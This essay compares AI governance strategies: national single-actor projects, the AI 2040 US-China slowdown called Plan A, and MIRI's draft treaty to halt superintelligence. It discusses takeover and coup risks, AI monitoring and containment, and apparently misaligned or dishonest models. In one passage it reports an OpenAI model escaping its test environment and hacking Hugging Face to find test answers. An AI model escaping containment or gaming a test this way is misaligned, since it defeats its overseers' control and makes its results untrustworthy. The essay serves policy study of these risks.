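Kokotajlo thinks solving alignment would take far longer than a few months. He argues in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that tests may miss the most dangerous failures, and that developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. Each delay might be manageable, but together they would probably add up to more than a year. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone.

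The main reply is that they would have AI to help them. Kokotajlo himself finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve the problem in a few years. A leader could also use its AI to gain more time, for example by inventing better ways to verify an international agreement or by demonstrating the danger to governments. But the leader can't rely on most of this help until it has AI it can trust, and the lead was meant to provide the time to develop that AI.

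The leading company may also have only a small lead. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading labs would be three to nine months apart in 2025, but a self-assessment in February 2026 put the gap at about zero to two months. Plan C assumes a gap of two to nine months. A company with a one-month lead would lose it by pausing for two months.

Greenblatt and Larsen write that AI takeover is arguably the most likely result of their own roadmap, since the company would have too few resources to be very safe. They recommend it for a company with a short lead and no treaty. A defender of the strategy can fairly say that even a bad plan is worth having in that situation. That is a good reason for a company to prepare for Plan C, but not for governments to prefer it to a longer slowdown.

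Plan B offers more time, but Charbel Raphael objects that competition from China could make the assumed one to three years illusory. Greenblatt replied briefly that the United States could sabotage Chinese AI companies. Charbel Raphael then asked Anthropic's Claude to redo the risk estimate, and Claude raised it from 13% to about 27%. A chatbot's guess isn't much evidence, but it shows how sensitive the estimate is to a single assumption about China.

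### Rivals who race harder or attack

*Preventive action* means using sabotage or force to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. If the United States can consider it, so can other countries. Barnett and Scher expect an openly military project to alarm other countries. China might respond by racing in earnest or by threatening to sabotage American data centers. China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so a project meant to beat it could make it a more dangerous competitor.

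*AI 2040* shows how this could escalate in its version of Plan B. The president merges the major US labs into one project and announces that countries outside the American coalition "will become our adversaries". Other governments ask how they can verify that the project is following its own rules and get no satisfying answer. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president is under pressure either to hand control to AI systems or to escalate toward war. *AI 2040* adds that a government could easily carry out the sabotage without the slowdown, which would remove the main reason for the sabotage.

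Aschenbrenner partly answers this, since the deal he would offer adversaries is meant in part to prevent a last-ditch attack. But adversaries may see defeat coming before the United States is ready to make the offer, when they have the strongest reason to attack. An earlier offer might help if they believed it, but the United States would then have less leverage and be less certain of winning.

A private company could attract less attention than a national project. Barnett and Scher accept that continued private development, with little government involvement, would alarm China less. This favors Plan C over Plan B, although China would presumably react once it realized how powerful the company's systems were.

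### What could go wrong with a national project

Barnett and Scher list seven ways in which a US national project could fail. The United States could lose its lead, dangerous capabilities could spread to terrorists, or the race could cause a war. Progress could stall because there isn't enough computing power or because current methods stop working. The AI could be misaligned. Even an aligned superintelligence might not provide a decisive strategic advantage, for instance because it couldn't prevent a nuclear power from retaliating. Finally, the project could fail politically, either because someone uses the AI to seize power or because fear of such abuse prevents anyone from using it.

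A plan that has to avoid seven failures needs good odds on each. If the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each one, it would succeed only 48% of the time (0.9<sup>7</sup>). The real chances aren't independent, and some of the remedies conflict. Moving slowly makes misalignment less likely but increases the danger of losing the lead. Tight secrecy protects the lead but makes a domestic power grab harder to notice. Stalled progress is also less worrying than the other failures, since it could leave everyone safe.

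Barnett and Scher rate the project as high-risk for loss of control, war and a harmful permanent political order, and low-risk for misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors. They think the project could solve only the easiest safety problems if it raced, because noticing the harder ones requires going slowly.

They do suggest ways to make the project less dangerous. It could aim for a specific strategic capability rather than a general superintelligence. It could also use AI workers to gain an economic advantage without making its systems more intelligent. If it discovered that continuing was too dangerous, it could switch to designing the technology for an international halt. But the people in charge might have to give up their power to make that switch, and it would be unwise to assume they would.

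A supporter of the project could accept the whole list and still ask what the alternative is. Barnett and Scher compare the project with a well-run halt, which they admit would be difficult to implement. One cautious project might look much better than several companies racing with no plan. But Barnett and Scher describe a project that is itself racing, which would make the comparison less favorable.

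### Seizing power with AI

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger from the people in charge. Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work, so a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

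A person or small group could use AI to seize power in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to them, and governments and armies could then adopt those systems without knowing. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that were far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and strategy. A single-actor transition makes this third route much easier, because it deliberately concentrates the best AI in one place. If the project is also secret, fewer people can object.

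A commenter on the *AI-enabled coups* discussion argues that an attempted coup would make an AI takeover more likely, even though some people might accept the risk of a human dictator in the hope of preventing one. People attempting a coup would have to trust their AI with the means to seize power, and they couldn't easily have other people supervise it at the same time. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. If the coup succeeded, though, that would suggest that the AI had been obedient.

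Supporters of a national project can reply that a democratic government has courts, a legislature and professional civil servants, while a private company has a chief executive and a board. That is an advantage if those institutions know what the project is doing and can stop it. Several private projects are another possible safeguard, since no single leader would have all the advanced AI. Barnett and Scher think this may help but consider the net effect unclear. Private developers could still produce extreme inequality, and someone who wanted power could use methods such as extortion.

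### Making the dominance temporary

Most supporters of a single-actor transition want any dominance to be temporary. A promise to give it up isn't enough, because a dominant leader could break it. One open question Barnett and Scher list is what recourse others would have if a party with unilateral control of AI development broke an agreement. Three arrangements could provide some recourse.

*Divided control* would prevent any one person or office from directing the AI alone. For example, the system might run military or hacking operations only if the executive, a legislative committee and two allied governments each supplied a separate cryptographic key. The keyholders would have to be independent, because a president who could dismiss all of them would effectively control every key. The AI would also have to be unable to bypass the keys, so this safeguard depends on solving at least part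 of the alignment problem.

*Published limits on use* would let outsiders know what the system was for and what counted as a violation, though they would also need a way to detect violations. The leader could allow safety research and the defense of computer networks, and forbid domestic political work and attacks on countries that weren't building dangerous AI. Kokotajlo wants developers to publish the values they train into their systems and how they do it, which would make secret loyalties much harder to hide. But publishing the training methods would also give them to the leader's rivals, so the leader might let independent inspectors see everything and publish only the rules and the inspectors' findings.

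*Fixed dates for handing over power* would keep an emergency arrangement from continuing by default. The project's authority should expire unless others vote to renew it, and the people voting should include those who would otherwise receive the power. If the leader alone could decide that the emergency wasn't over, it could always find a reason to extend its authority. Some reasons might be good, such as an unsolved alignment problem, so a date that allowed no extension could be dangerous.

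The date for handing over power also has to arrive while the leader still depends on other people. If an American project needs chips from Taiwan, money from Congress and data centers in allied countries, any of them can stop it, but once it has its own automated factories and army, it can ignore the date. Handing over a little power early is therefore worth more than a promise to hand over all of it later. However, allies who can stop the leader from abusing its position can also stop it from acting quickly against a reckless rival.

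## The case for a verified slowdown shared by the United States and China

A front-runner has little time for safety because somebody is chasing it. If the two leading countries slowed down together, neither would need a lead to gain time, and neither would gain dominance that it later had to give up. The most detailed proposal of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo released in July 2026. They present its year-by-year story about a policy called Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

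The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario but isn't a listed author, explains its ground rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would, including by cheating when that is to its advantage. Readers therefore can't object that the American president is unusually wise, because the scenario assumes it. But the scenario fails on its own terms if China's behavior is implausible or if cheating would break the deal.

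### What the two countries agree to

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US election. The new president decides that the race has become too dangerous and proposes a joint system of regulation to China, which accepts. The two governments consult other countries from the start, and within a year or two most major countries have joined them in a body called the Consortium. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, everyone then temporarily stops training new models, and training resumes under common rules after long negotiations.

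The deal bans runaway intelligence explosions but allows most other AI work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek can still train and sell models below a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Each government regulates its own companies, so there is no world regulator.

| Year in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 2029 | The United States and China make the deal |
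| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under the shared ceiling |
| 2032 | The US limit stands at 80 million robots and 5 billion chips (counted as Nvidia H100s) |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85% a year |
| 2033 | The US government starts paying each citizen $25,000 a year |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries stop raising the ceiling, at roughly the level of the best human experts |
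| 2035 | The payment reaches $1.6 million a year |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have jobs |
| 2040 | Governments give trusted AI the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

Kokotajlo explains these numbers, which are strange for a slowdown, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* by treating expert-level AI as an extra population of workers. The human population grows by a percent or two a year, but the AI population could double once or twice a year, as fast as factories could make chips and robots. Once it outgrew the human workforce, the whole economy would grow at about the same pace. According to a footnote in the scenario, which a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or an average of 70% a year.

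Governments could allow faster growth, but they hold it to about one doubling a year by selling a limited number of permits for robots and chips. The proceeds fund the payments to citizens. The payment rises 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubled annually would grow only fourfold, so the later payment figure presumably depends a lot on the adjustment for collapsing prices. A reviewer argues in *Plan A by AI 2040* that the limit on robots would slow growth significantly, and that a robot permit would cost more than the scenario's $200,000.

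### The pause before superintelligence

The two countries would stop at expert-level AI because people might still be able to contain it. Astral Codex Ten describes data centers with outside connections so slow that a system would need decades to copy itself out. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything each system does and report suspicious behavior to people.

Kokotajlo expects that researchers would probably find these systems to be misaligned, perhaps because training had taught them to be dishonest sometimes. With a few years, the researchers could change the training and study the models' internal workings until they had AI that was honest in ordinary situations, though they couldn't prove it would remain honest in extraordinary ones. They could then use enormous numbers of these systems to look for a more dependable method, and if they found none, governments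 could extend the pause past 2040.

Some people at MIRI think the plan would fail before this point, because officials would approve a system that only seemed to be aligned. Kokotajlo calls poor decisions by regulators the team's top concern. Even if governments adopted Plan A, he thinks the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15%, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone".

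Despite that risk, Alexander argues against a fifty-year pause because agreements don't last. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before lapsing in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer pause would also give a secret project more time to succeed, and better chips and algorithms would eventually allow a university-sized cluster to train dangerous AI. The proposed length of about ten years is a compromise, and Kokotajlo would lengthen it if alignment research went badly or shorten it if the deal looked likely to collapse.

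### Spreading capability on purpose

Under Plan A, the two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips. Few companies design these chips and few factories make them, so the governments can order them to sell only to licensed customers and can send inspectors to check. The governments trace older chips through sales records and move them to data centers that the other side can inspect. Plan A estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects.

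Kokotajlo points out that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could cheat on a slowdown deal and reach superintelligence in two years should also think that today's giant data centers could do it in months. If cheating would make the deal that hard to enforce, carrying on without one is also more dangerous.

Controlling chips wouldn't stop one company from having much better AI than everyone else. To prevent that, the authors propose what they call *total research transparency*. Companies would publish what happens in the data centers where they train their most advanced models, including the designs, training methods and alignment techniques. They would keep customers' conversations private and wouldn't have to release the finished models' weights. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the safety rationale in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary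 and stop doing that".

Publication also affects who holds power. Rivals can copy the best methods, so several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability. A leading company would normally try to prevent this, but it is a goal of the policy. If AI eventually runs most of the economy and the armed forces, whoever controls the AI has most of the power, and the policy is meant to divide that control among many separate groups. A dozen chief executives and three presidents could still form an oligarchy, but everyone else could at least see what they were training their systems to value, which Kokotajlo likens to reading the ingredients on a food label.

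But countries with the same methods can still be very unequal. Under the deal, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps its lead in computing power, which the scenario's version of the agreement locks in. With equally good software, the country with more chips can run more AI workers. Faster economic growth could also make one country stronger than the other. In Alexander's example, if the two economies started out equal and the American one grew by 150% a year while the Chinese one grew by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years, since (2.5/2)^10 is about 9.3.

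This is why the countries also limit robots and chips and confine AI-run industry to special zones that they can all monitor. The *Plan A by AI 2040* reviewer expects these limits to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious split that both sides would accept. An equal split would end the United States' advantage, while one based on present strength would require China to accept second place for the whole decade.

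Other countries have much less say. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth. If the United States and China agreed on something, Brazil or France couldn't stop them. The arrangement is therefore multipolar mainly because those two are likely to go on distrusting each other rather than form a lasting alliance.

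The plan also does more to divide power between countries than within them. Friedman objects that AI could further concentrate power in China's Party-state. Kokotajlo concedes that publication and competition might not stop a U.S. president who wanted to be a dictator. He would add AI advisers that help voters notice when they are losing power, limits on AI designed for persuasion, and oversight of the president by a congressional committee or the Supreme Court.

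### Data centers that a rival can destroy

The authors worry that any international deal might break down, so they planned for a collapse. A slowdown that failed could be worse than no slowdown, because countries would keep building data centers in the meantime. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country one year away from superintelligence in 2029. By 2033, it might have enough extra computing power to get there in a month. Others would have much less time to react, and whoever moved first could gain an enormous lead. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, calls this problem "dry tinder".

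Plan A's safeguard is *mutually assured compute destruction*, which lets each country destroy the data centers its rival has built since the deal. One way is to design new chips so that they stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the other country. A cruder way is to put the buildings somewhere else, with American data centers in Mongolia, say, and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, China could seize the American sites, and the Americans would presumably wreck their own chips before that happened. Nobody would have to fire missiles at Virginia. (If Canadians didn't want to host a rival power's data centers, Kokotajlo would look for another country that did, in return for money or some influence over AI.)

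This safeguard is meant to be very damaging to any government that uses it. A government that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own, so it wouldn't attack over a tariff dispute. It would attack only to prevent something worse, such as a rival's secret race to superintelligence.

Davidson objects that the expense also makes the threat less believable. A nuclear attack would destroy a country's cities, giving it a strong reason to retaliate. But a country whose rival breaks the AI deal still has a working economy, which it can keep by not retaliating.

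A rough calculation shows when the threat would be believable. Suppose a country loses *L* by destroying the data centers, which reliably stops its rival. If it does nothing, it loses *D* if the rival's superintelligence turns out badly and nothing otherwise. The country should act if the probability of a bad result is greater than *L*/*D*. If *D* is ten times *L*, that threshold is 10%. As the economy depends more on AI, *L* grows. If *L* doubles and *D* stays the same, the threshold rises to 20%. The possibility that destroying data centers would start a war raises it further. The safeguard could therefore weaken over the same years in which new chips made it more necessary.

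Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He imagines a new American president who favors faster AI, some real progress on alignment, and companies that claim to have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments think the companies are probably right and are unwilling to wreck their own economies over a small chance of disaster, so the United States calls their bluff. Kokotajlo replies that this would still be better than the present race, because the world would have had several years to study the problem, and governments would hold back only if the danger looked modest. That is fair, but it relies on governments judging the danger correctly, and they might have only a month to do so.

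Davidson would rather avoid the stockpile of chips by halting data center construction while letting software improve. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable, but thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to break safety methods than more copies of a familiar kind. Extra computing power could also make safer designs practical. If a safer design needed ten times as much computing power, a country with a rapidly growing supply could provide it within a year or two, whereas a country with a fixed supply would have to run a tenth as much AI. Kokotajlo adds that a government can't undo the discovery of an algorithm the way it can destroy a data center.

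Plan A has the last problem too. Destroying the new chips would return each country to roughly its 2029 hardware, but everyone would still know the methods companies had published since then, and more companies would be able to use them. Plan A is meant to limit this by slowing the development of new algorithms and getting most progress from larger training runs, as the AI Futures Project discussion explains. Even so, if the agreement collapsed, there could be more actors racing than at the start.

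### Why each government might accept

China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position, and it would also get to read American research. But Chinese leaders may not think they need a tie. Kokotajlo believes they probably don't take loss of control seriously at present and expect to overtake the United States in the long run. If they keep thinking this, he doesn't expect them to want a deal.

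He thinks two things could change their minds. One is an alarming incident. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The other is realizing that China has too few chips to catch up before superintelligence arrives. At that point even a six-month American monopoly would look dangerous.

The United States would be giving something up, and Kokotajlo guesses that it would be more reluctant than China. He argues to Americans that winning the race wouldn't protect them from their own AI, or from a president or chief executive who used it to end American democracy. A nuclear-armed country that expected to lose everything might also go to war. Only a few people could hope to end up as rulers, and even they might lose to each other.

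These arguments work best when China believes it is losing and the United States believes its lead isn't worth keeping. China may prefer to keep trying to catch up if the American lead is small, and the United States may prefer to win if it is large. The deal could, for instance, give the United States a larger share of computing power in return for publishing its research, but each change that pleases one side makes the deal less attractive to the other.

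The deal could also fail even if both governments wanted it. American export controls have led to smuggling, and Beijing may not know where all the smuggled chips are. If it doesn't, it couldn't prove its good faith. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

He doesn't think the two governments would have to trust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were on very bad terms until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, but they then planned a war together while Soviet spies were stealing the secrets of the atomic bomb. This is an encouraging example of how fast enemies can begin to cooperate, but the two countries had an obvious common enemy, and many officials don't yet see AI as one.

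### Would an American government do it?

Friedman complains that Plan A's president behaves as if the United States were "a unitary executive machine", but private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress writes the laws and controls the money, and courts would hear the companies' claims. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement suspects that a government frightened enough to make this deal would take over the AI companies. A takeover would put the country's best AI under one authority, which Plan A is supposed to prevent.

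Kokotajlo says his team's estimates of the chance that Plan A or something like it happens range from roughly 5% to 20%. But he thinks what is politically possible can change quickly. The Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of an Anthropic model. In about a hundred war games run by the team, players quite often agreed on a US-China shutdown, though usually too late to help. Players don't have to face voters or shareholders, so this is weak evidence about real governments.

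Kokotajlo has conceded more to the researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that domestic concerns may drive AI policy more than the race with China does. Many Americans already want strict regulation whatever China does. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with American rules and then moved to a treaty. For example, the government could require AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which now take up perhaps half. He guesses this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. China would catch up only a little, because its developers copy so much from American ones.

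Another common complaint is that controlling chips requires a global surveillance state. Alexander rejects this in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Inspectors could ignore people's laptops because an estimated 99% or so of the relevant computing power is in large data centers. This argument weakens over time. Alexander says in *Introducing Plan A* that completely preventing dangerous AI from becoming cheap to train could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", which is one of his reasons for wanting to finish within a couple of decades.

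### Does openness help the wrong people?

Published research could help people outside the deal build superintelligence. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion fears that somebody will publish a method efficient enough to do so on modest hardware, which would make restrictions on data centers useless. The commenter would make it a crime to spread advanced AI research and would station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

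One author replied that this might have some benefits, but that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant objected that if both governments secretly knew of such a method, each could run it without telling the other, and the deal would be no more stable than before. This seems right about the two great powers, but secrecy would still keep the method from terrorists and small companies, at least for a while.

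Kokotajlo relies on other defenses against those smaller actors. Companies would keep their models' weights private, so terrorists couldn't remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Governments would also spend heavily on protection. He admits this is one of his less satisfying answers, especially for biological weapons, where one attacker may be able to defeat a much richer defender.

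### What if the forecasts are wrong?

The plan assumes that AI will soon be able to do AI research without people. Kokotajlo's median estimate for this is the end of 2028. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted to know how the ideal plan would change if progress were slower. Alexander replies in the original essay that if AI is on course to produce only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and the plan hardly matters.

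Even if progress stalled, the United States would have made two concessions it couldn't easily reverse. American companies would already have published their best methods, and China would hold the switches to their newest data centers. The ceiling on capability would matter little, since nobody would reach it.

Fast progress would create a different problem. Kokotajlo thinks real events will probably move somewhat faster than in the scenario before the deal is made. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centers would take a year or two to get ready, so governments that waited for proof of danger might not have the equipment to verify a deal. Building it now would be useful under either forecast and wouldn't commit anyone to the rest of Plan A.

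### Who has the weapons in 2040?

If the plan works, nobody has pulled ahead and researchers have AI they can trust. In Alexander's account, governments then give that AI final authority over things like nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep making ordinary policy. If a president attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI would refuse.

The scenario describes the steps toward this point much more fully than the balance of power after it. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds a similar gap earlier in the story. When American officials object to something a Chinese company is training, the two presidents "bargain and threaten", and eventually both countries ban it. The essay argues that this isn't much of an agreement, because each side can see what the other is doing but they have no procedure except pressure for settling a dispute. Kokotajlo defends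 the pressure, arguing that it stops whatever frightens a great power most and leaves lesser disagreements to normal diplomacy.

In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors suggests that sufficiently wise AI could solve nearly all of the later problems, and that people should mostly leave them to it. The author acknowledges that making AI that wise may be very difficult and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

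This leaves open who would control the AI that controlled the weapons. If one jointly built system could refuse orders from both Washington and Beijing, it could overrule every government on the use of force, and the outcome would be unipolar even if the system were benevolent. Alexander thinks it more likely that each country would choose the values of its own systems, or let companies and individuals choose them, and that the systems would bargain over conflicts. The world would then have several powers, but their bargaining strength would depend partly on how many chips each had, and the scenario's deal reserves the larger share of chips for the United States.

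## The case for halting work on superintelligence

Plan A would let companies keep training stronger models until AI roughly matched the best human experts, and only then pause. Researchers at MIRI would stop much sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen draft articles that would halt progress in general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. An earlier version, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues also presented the proposal at a 2026 conference, with the same thresholds but without the articles' text.

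### What countries would promise

Each member would promise not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from developing it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the working rules limit the amount of computation used in training, measured in *FLOPs* (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their purpose.

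| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and consent from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an older model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

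A training run at the upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cost about a million dollars. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much computation, so the limit is well below what leading developers were already using in 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers can calculate a run's FLOP in advance but learn what the model can do only after training it. MIRI admits it is gambling that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP won't be enough for superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. It compares setting the limit to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. This uncertainty is a good reason to choose a low limit, but negotiators can't use it to work out how low the limit should be.

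Members would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and put it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

Limiting computation wouldn't be enough, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and MIRI later suggested the factor might be as high as 60. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of training on many scattered computers. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited work, though research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Plan A would do nearly the opposite by requiring companies to publish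 their methods.

A ban on research may be easier to enforce than it sounds, because fairly few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, track their jobs and place auditors in organizations that used to do AI research. They could also pay former AI researchers to do safer work, as an international center founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

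The rules mostly cover training because they assume that existing models can't do much to advance AI. If they could, inspectors would also have to check what people were using them for, which is harder and more intrusive than checking training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to matter. Since then, Claude has trained other models without human direction in Anthropic's alignment experiment, so the assumption may already be out of date.

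### Why not proceed carefully?

Scher and colleagues don't expect developers to learn how to align superintelligence before they build it. If they are right, it matters little who builds it. A careful company would use up its lead without finding a solution, and a joint project of many governments wouldn't have one either. A balance of power among several superintelligences wouldn't help people much if all of them were misaligned. The only lasting protection would be to build no superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely.

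Supporters of a single-actor transition and of Plan A mostly reject the first step because they expect AI of roughly human ability to do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger AI may itself be misaligned. They concede that the approach might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today. They therefore argue only that nobody should be confident in automated alignment research, not that it will fail.

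The argument also depends on the assumption that one misaligned superintelligence could defeat everyone else's defenses. People who favor a balance of power, or heavy investment in defensive technology, are more hopeful that defenses would hold. Besides biological weapons, Scher and colleagues point to cybersecurity, where defenders could eventually win but AI may learn to break into important systems before anyone has secured them.

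Finally, governments have to be able to stop everyone for long enough, which Scott Alexander doubts they could do for fifty years.

Someone can be much more optimistic about alignment and still support a halt. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to justify one. Carlsmith asks people who consider the risk far-fetched what they would think of restraining AI if they changed their minds. But if the risk is 10%, the other strategies would not all fail. A careful leader or a shorter pause might greatly reduce the risk, so governments would have to compare the dangers of each plan.

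Suppose a halt that lasts until researchers solve alignment removes the risk of AI takeover, while a halt that collapses leaves the world in Greenblatt's Plan D, where only a small team takes safety seriously. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 45% under Plan D, so the halt is safer than Plan A if its chance of collapsing is below 7/45, or about 16%. Lifland's estimates of 28% and 75% raise that threshold to 37%. Someone who thought alignment was nearly hopeless, and put the two risks at 90% and 95%, should prefer the halt even if it had a 94% chance of collapsing. People who agree on how likely a halt is to collapse can therefore still disagree about whether to attempt one.

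### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the work of the technical body that runs inspections and updates the thresholds. The head of that body could change a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A new American president who wanted looser limits would therefore need China's consent.

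The same rule makes the agreement hard to enforce against its founders. A surprise inspection requires consensus on the council, and a formal finding that a country has broken the rules apparently does too. China could block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block one at home. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and its inspectors at declared data centers. As a last resort, it could take preventive measures, which the draft calls "Protective Actions". Any member could take them on credible evidence, and the council would review them for compliance.

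Other members would have little influence. They could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed to it, so in principle the United States and China could rewrite the agreement for everyone. Scher and colleagues defend the small council because it reflects who leads in AI and can respond quickly. They think other powerful countries might join it, though each new member with a veto would make the rules harder to change.

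Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither founding government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes starting with smaller steps, such as advance notice of large training runs and a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure.

### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without stopping anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition therefore has to recruit or stop every other serious developer.

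The main incentive to join is that only members could own large numbers of AI chips. Poorer countries could also get technical help and access to the coalition's computers. In a November 2025 post on non-member states, MIRI argues that the coalition could work even if some countries stayed out, because so few companies can make advanced chips. American companies design most of them, Taiwanese factories produce the processors, and one Dutch company makes the essential lithography machines. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Taiwan's status makes its membership awkward, but it already accepts nuclear inspections without having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

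Countries that still refused could face sanctions and bans on their AI services. Researchers who moved there to continue prohibited work would risk arrest. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centers. They would have to try other methods first unless there was an emergency. They would also have to explain publicly what they were doing and stop once the threat was gone. The draft forbids them to use such an attack as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. Members wouldn't have to take part, but they would have to let others take reasonable measures.

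Members would also promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. A country outside the agreement wouldn't have promised this, and if it had nuclear weapons, an attack on its data centers could start the kind of war that the agreement's supporters hope to prevent. MIRI cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as precedents, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The world has survived that failure, but by their account a single failure to stop superintelligence could kill everyone.

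### A unipolar power over one technology?

This coalition could overrule any other country's decision to build superintelligence, even if that country had never joined. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and would remain subject to preventive action afterwards. As long as its two founders agreed, the coalition would be a narrow unipolar power, like a shared institution whose only task is to prevent dangerous AI.

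It would also be divided at the top, because the council could not order either founder to do anything against its will. A reader commenting on *The Coalition*, another MIRI post, hopes that the United States and China will keep the technology from everyone else, as the United States and Russia did with nuclear weapons, and thinks this is much less risky than fighting each other. That seems right, but the agreement would then be enforced most firmly against countries with no vote.

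The coalition's power might extend beyond AI. A council that decides who may own AI chips can pressure every economy that uses them. The founders could threaten to withhold chips in a trade dispute, and the threat would grow as other countries came to depend on AI.

### The costs of stopping

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would deprive people of the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades, and would hurt the AI industry and financial markets. Existing models and specialized systems would make up for some of these losses, but patients would have to wait longer for any cure that a more capable general model would have helped to find.

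The draft says it would also give up the US technological lead, but it may overstate the loss. American companies could keep using their best existing models, and Chinese companies couldn't legally train new ones to match them. China could buy chips, because sales between members would normally be approved, but the United States could veto its purchases of chip-making equipment. The ban on research into better chip manufacturing could also prevent China from developing methods it lacks. Chinese negotiators might reasonably complain that the halt would keep China in second place.

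Verification could expose trade secrets or classified information, because a developer would have to let inspectors examine all its training code and data for any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The inspectors would work under supervision and couldn't take data away. Military sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, but Scher and colleagues admit that this unequal treatment might make the agreement seem unfair.

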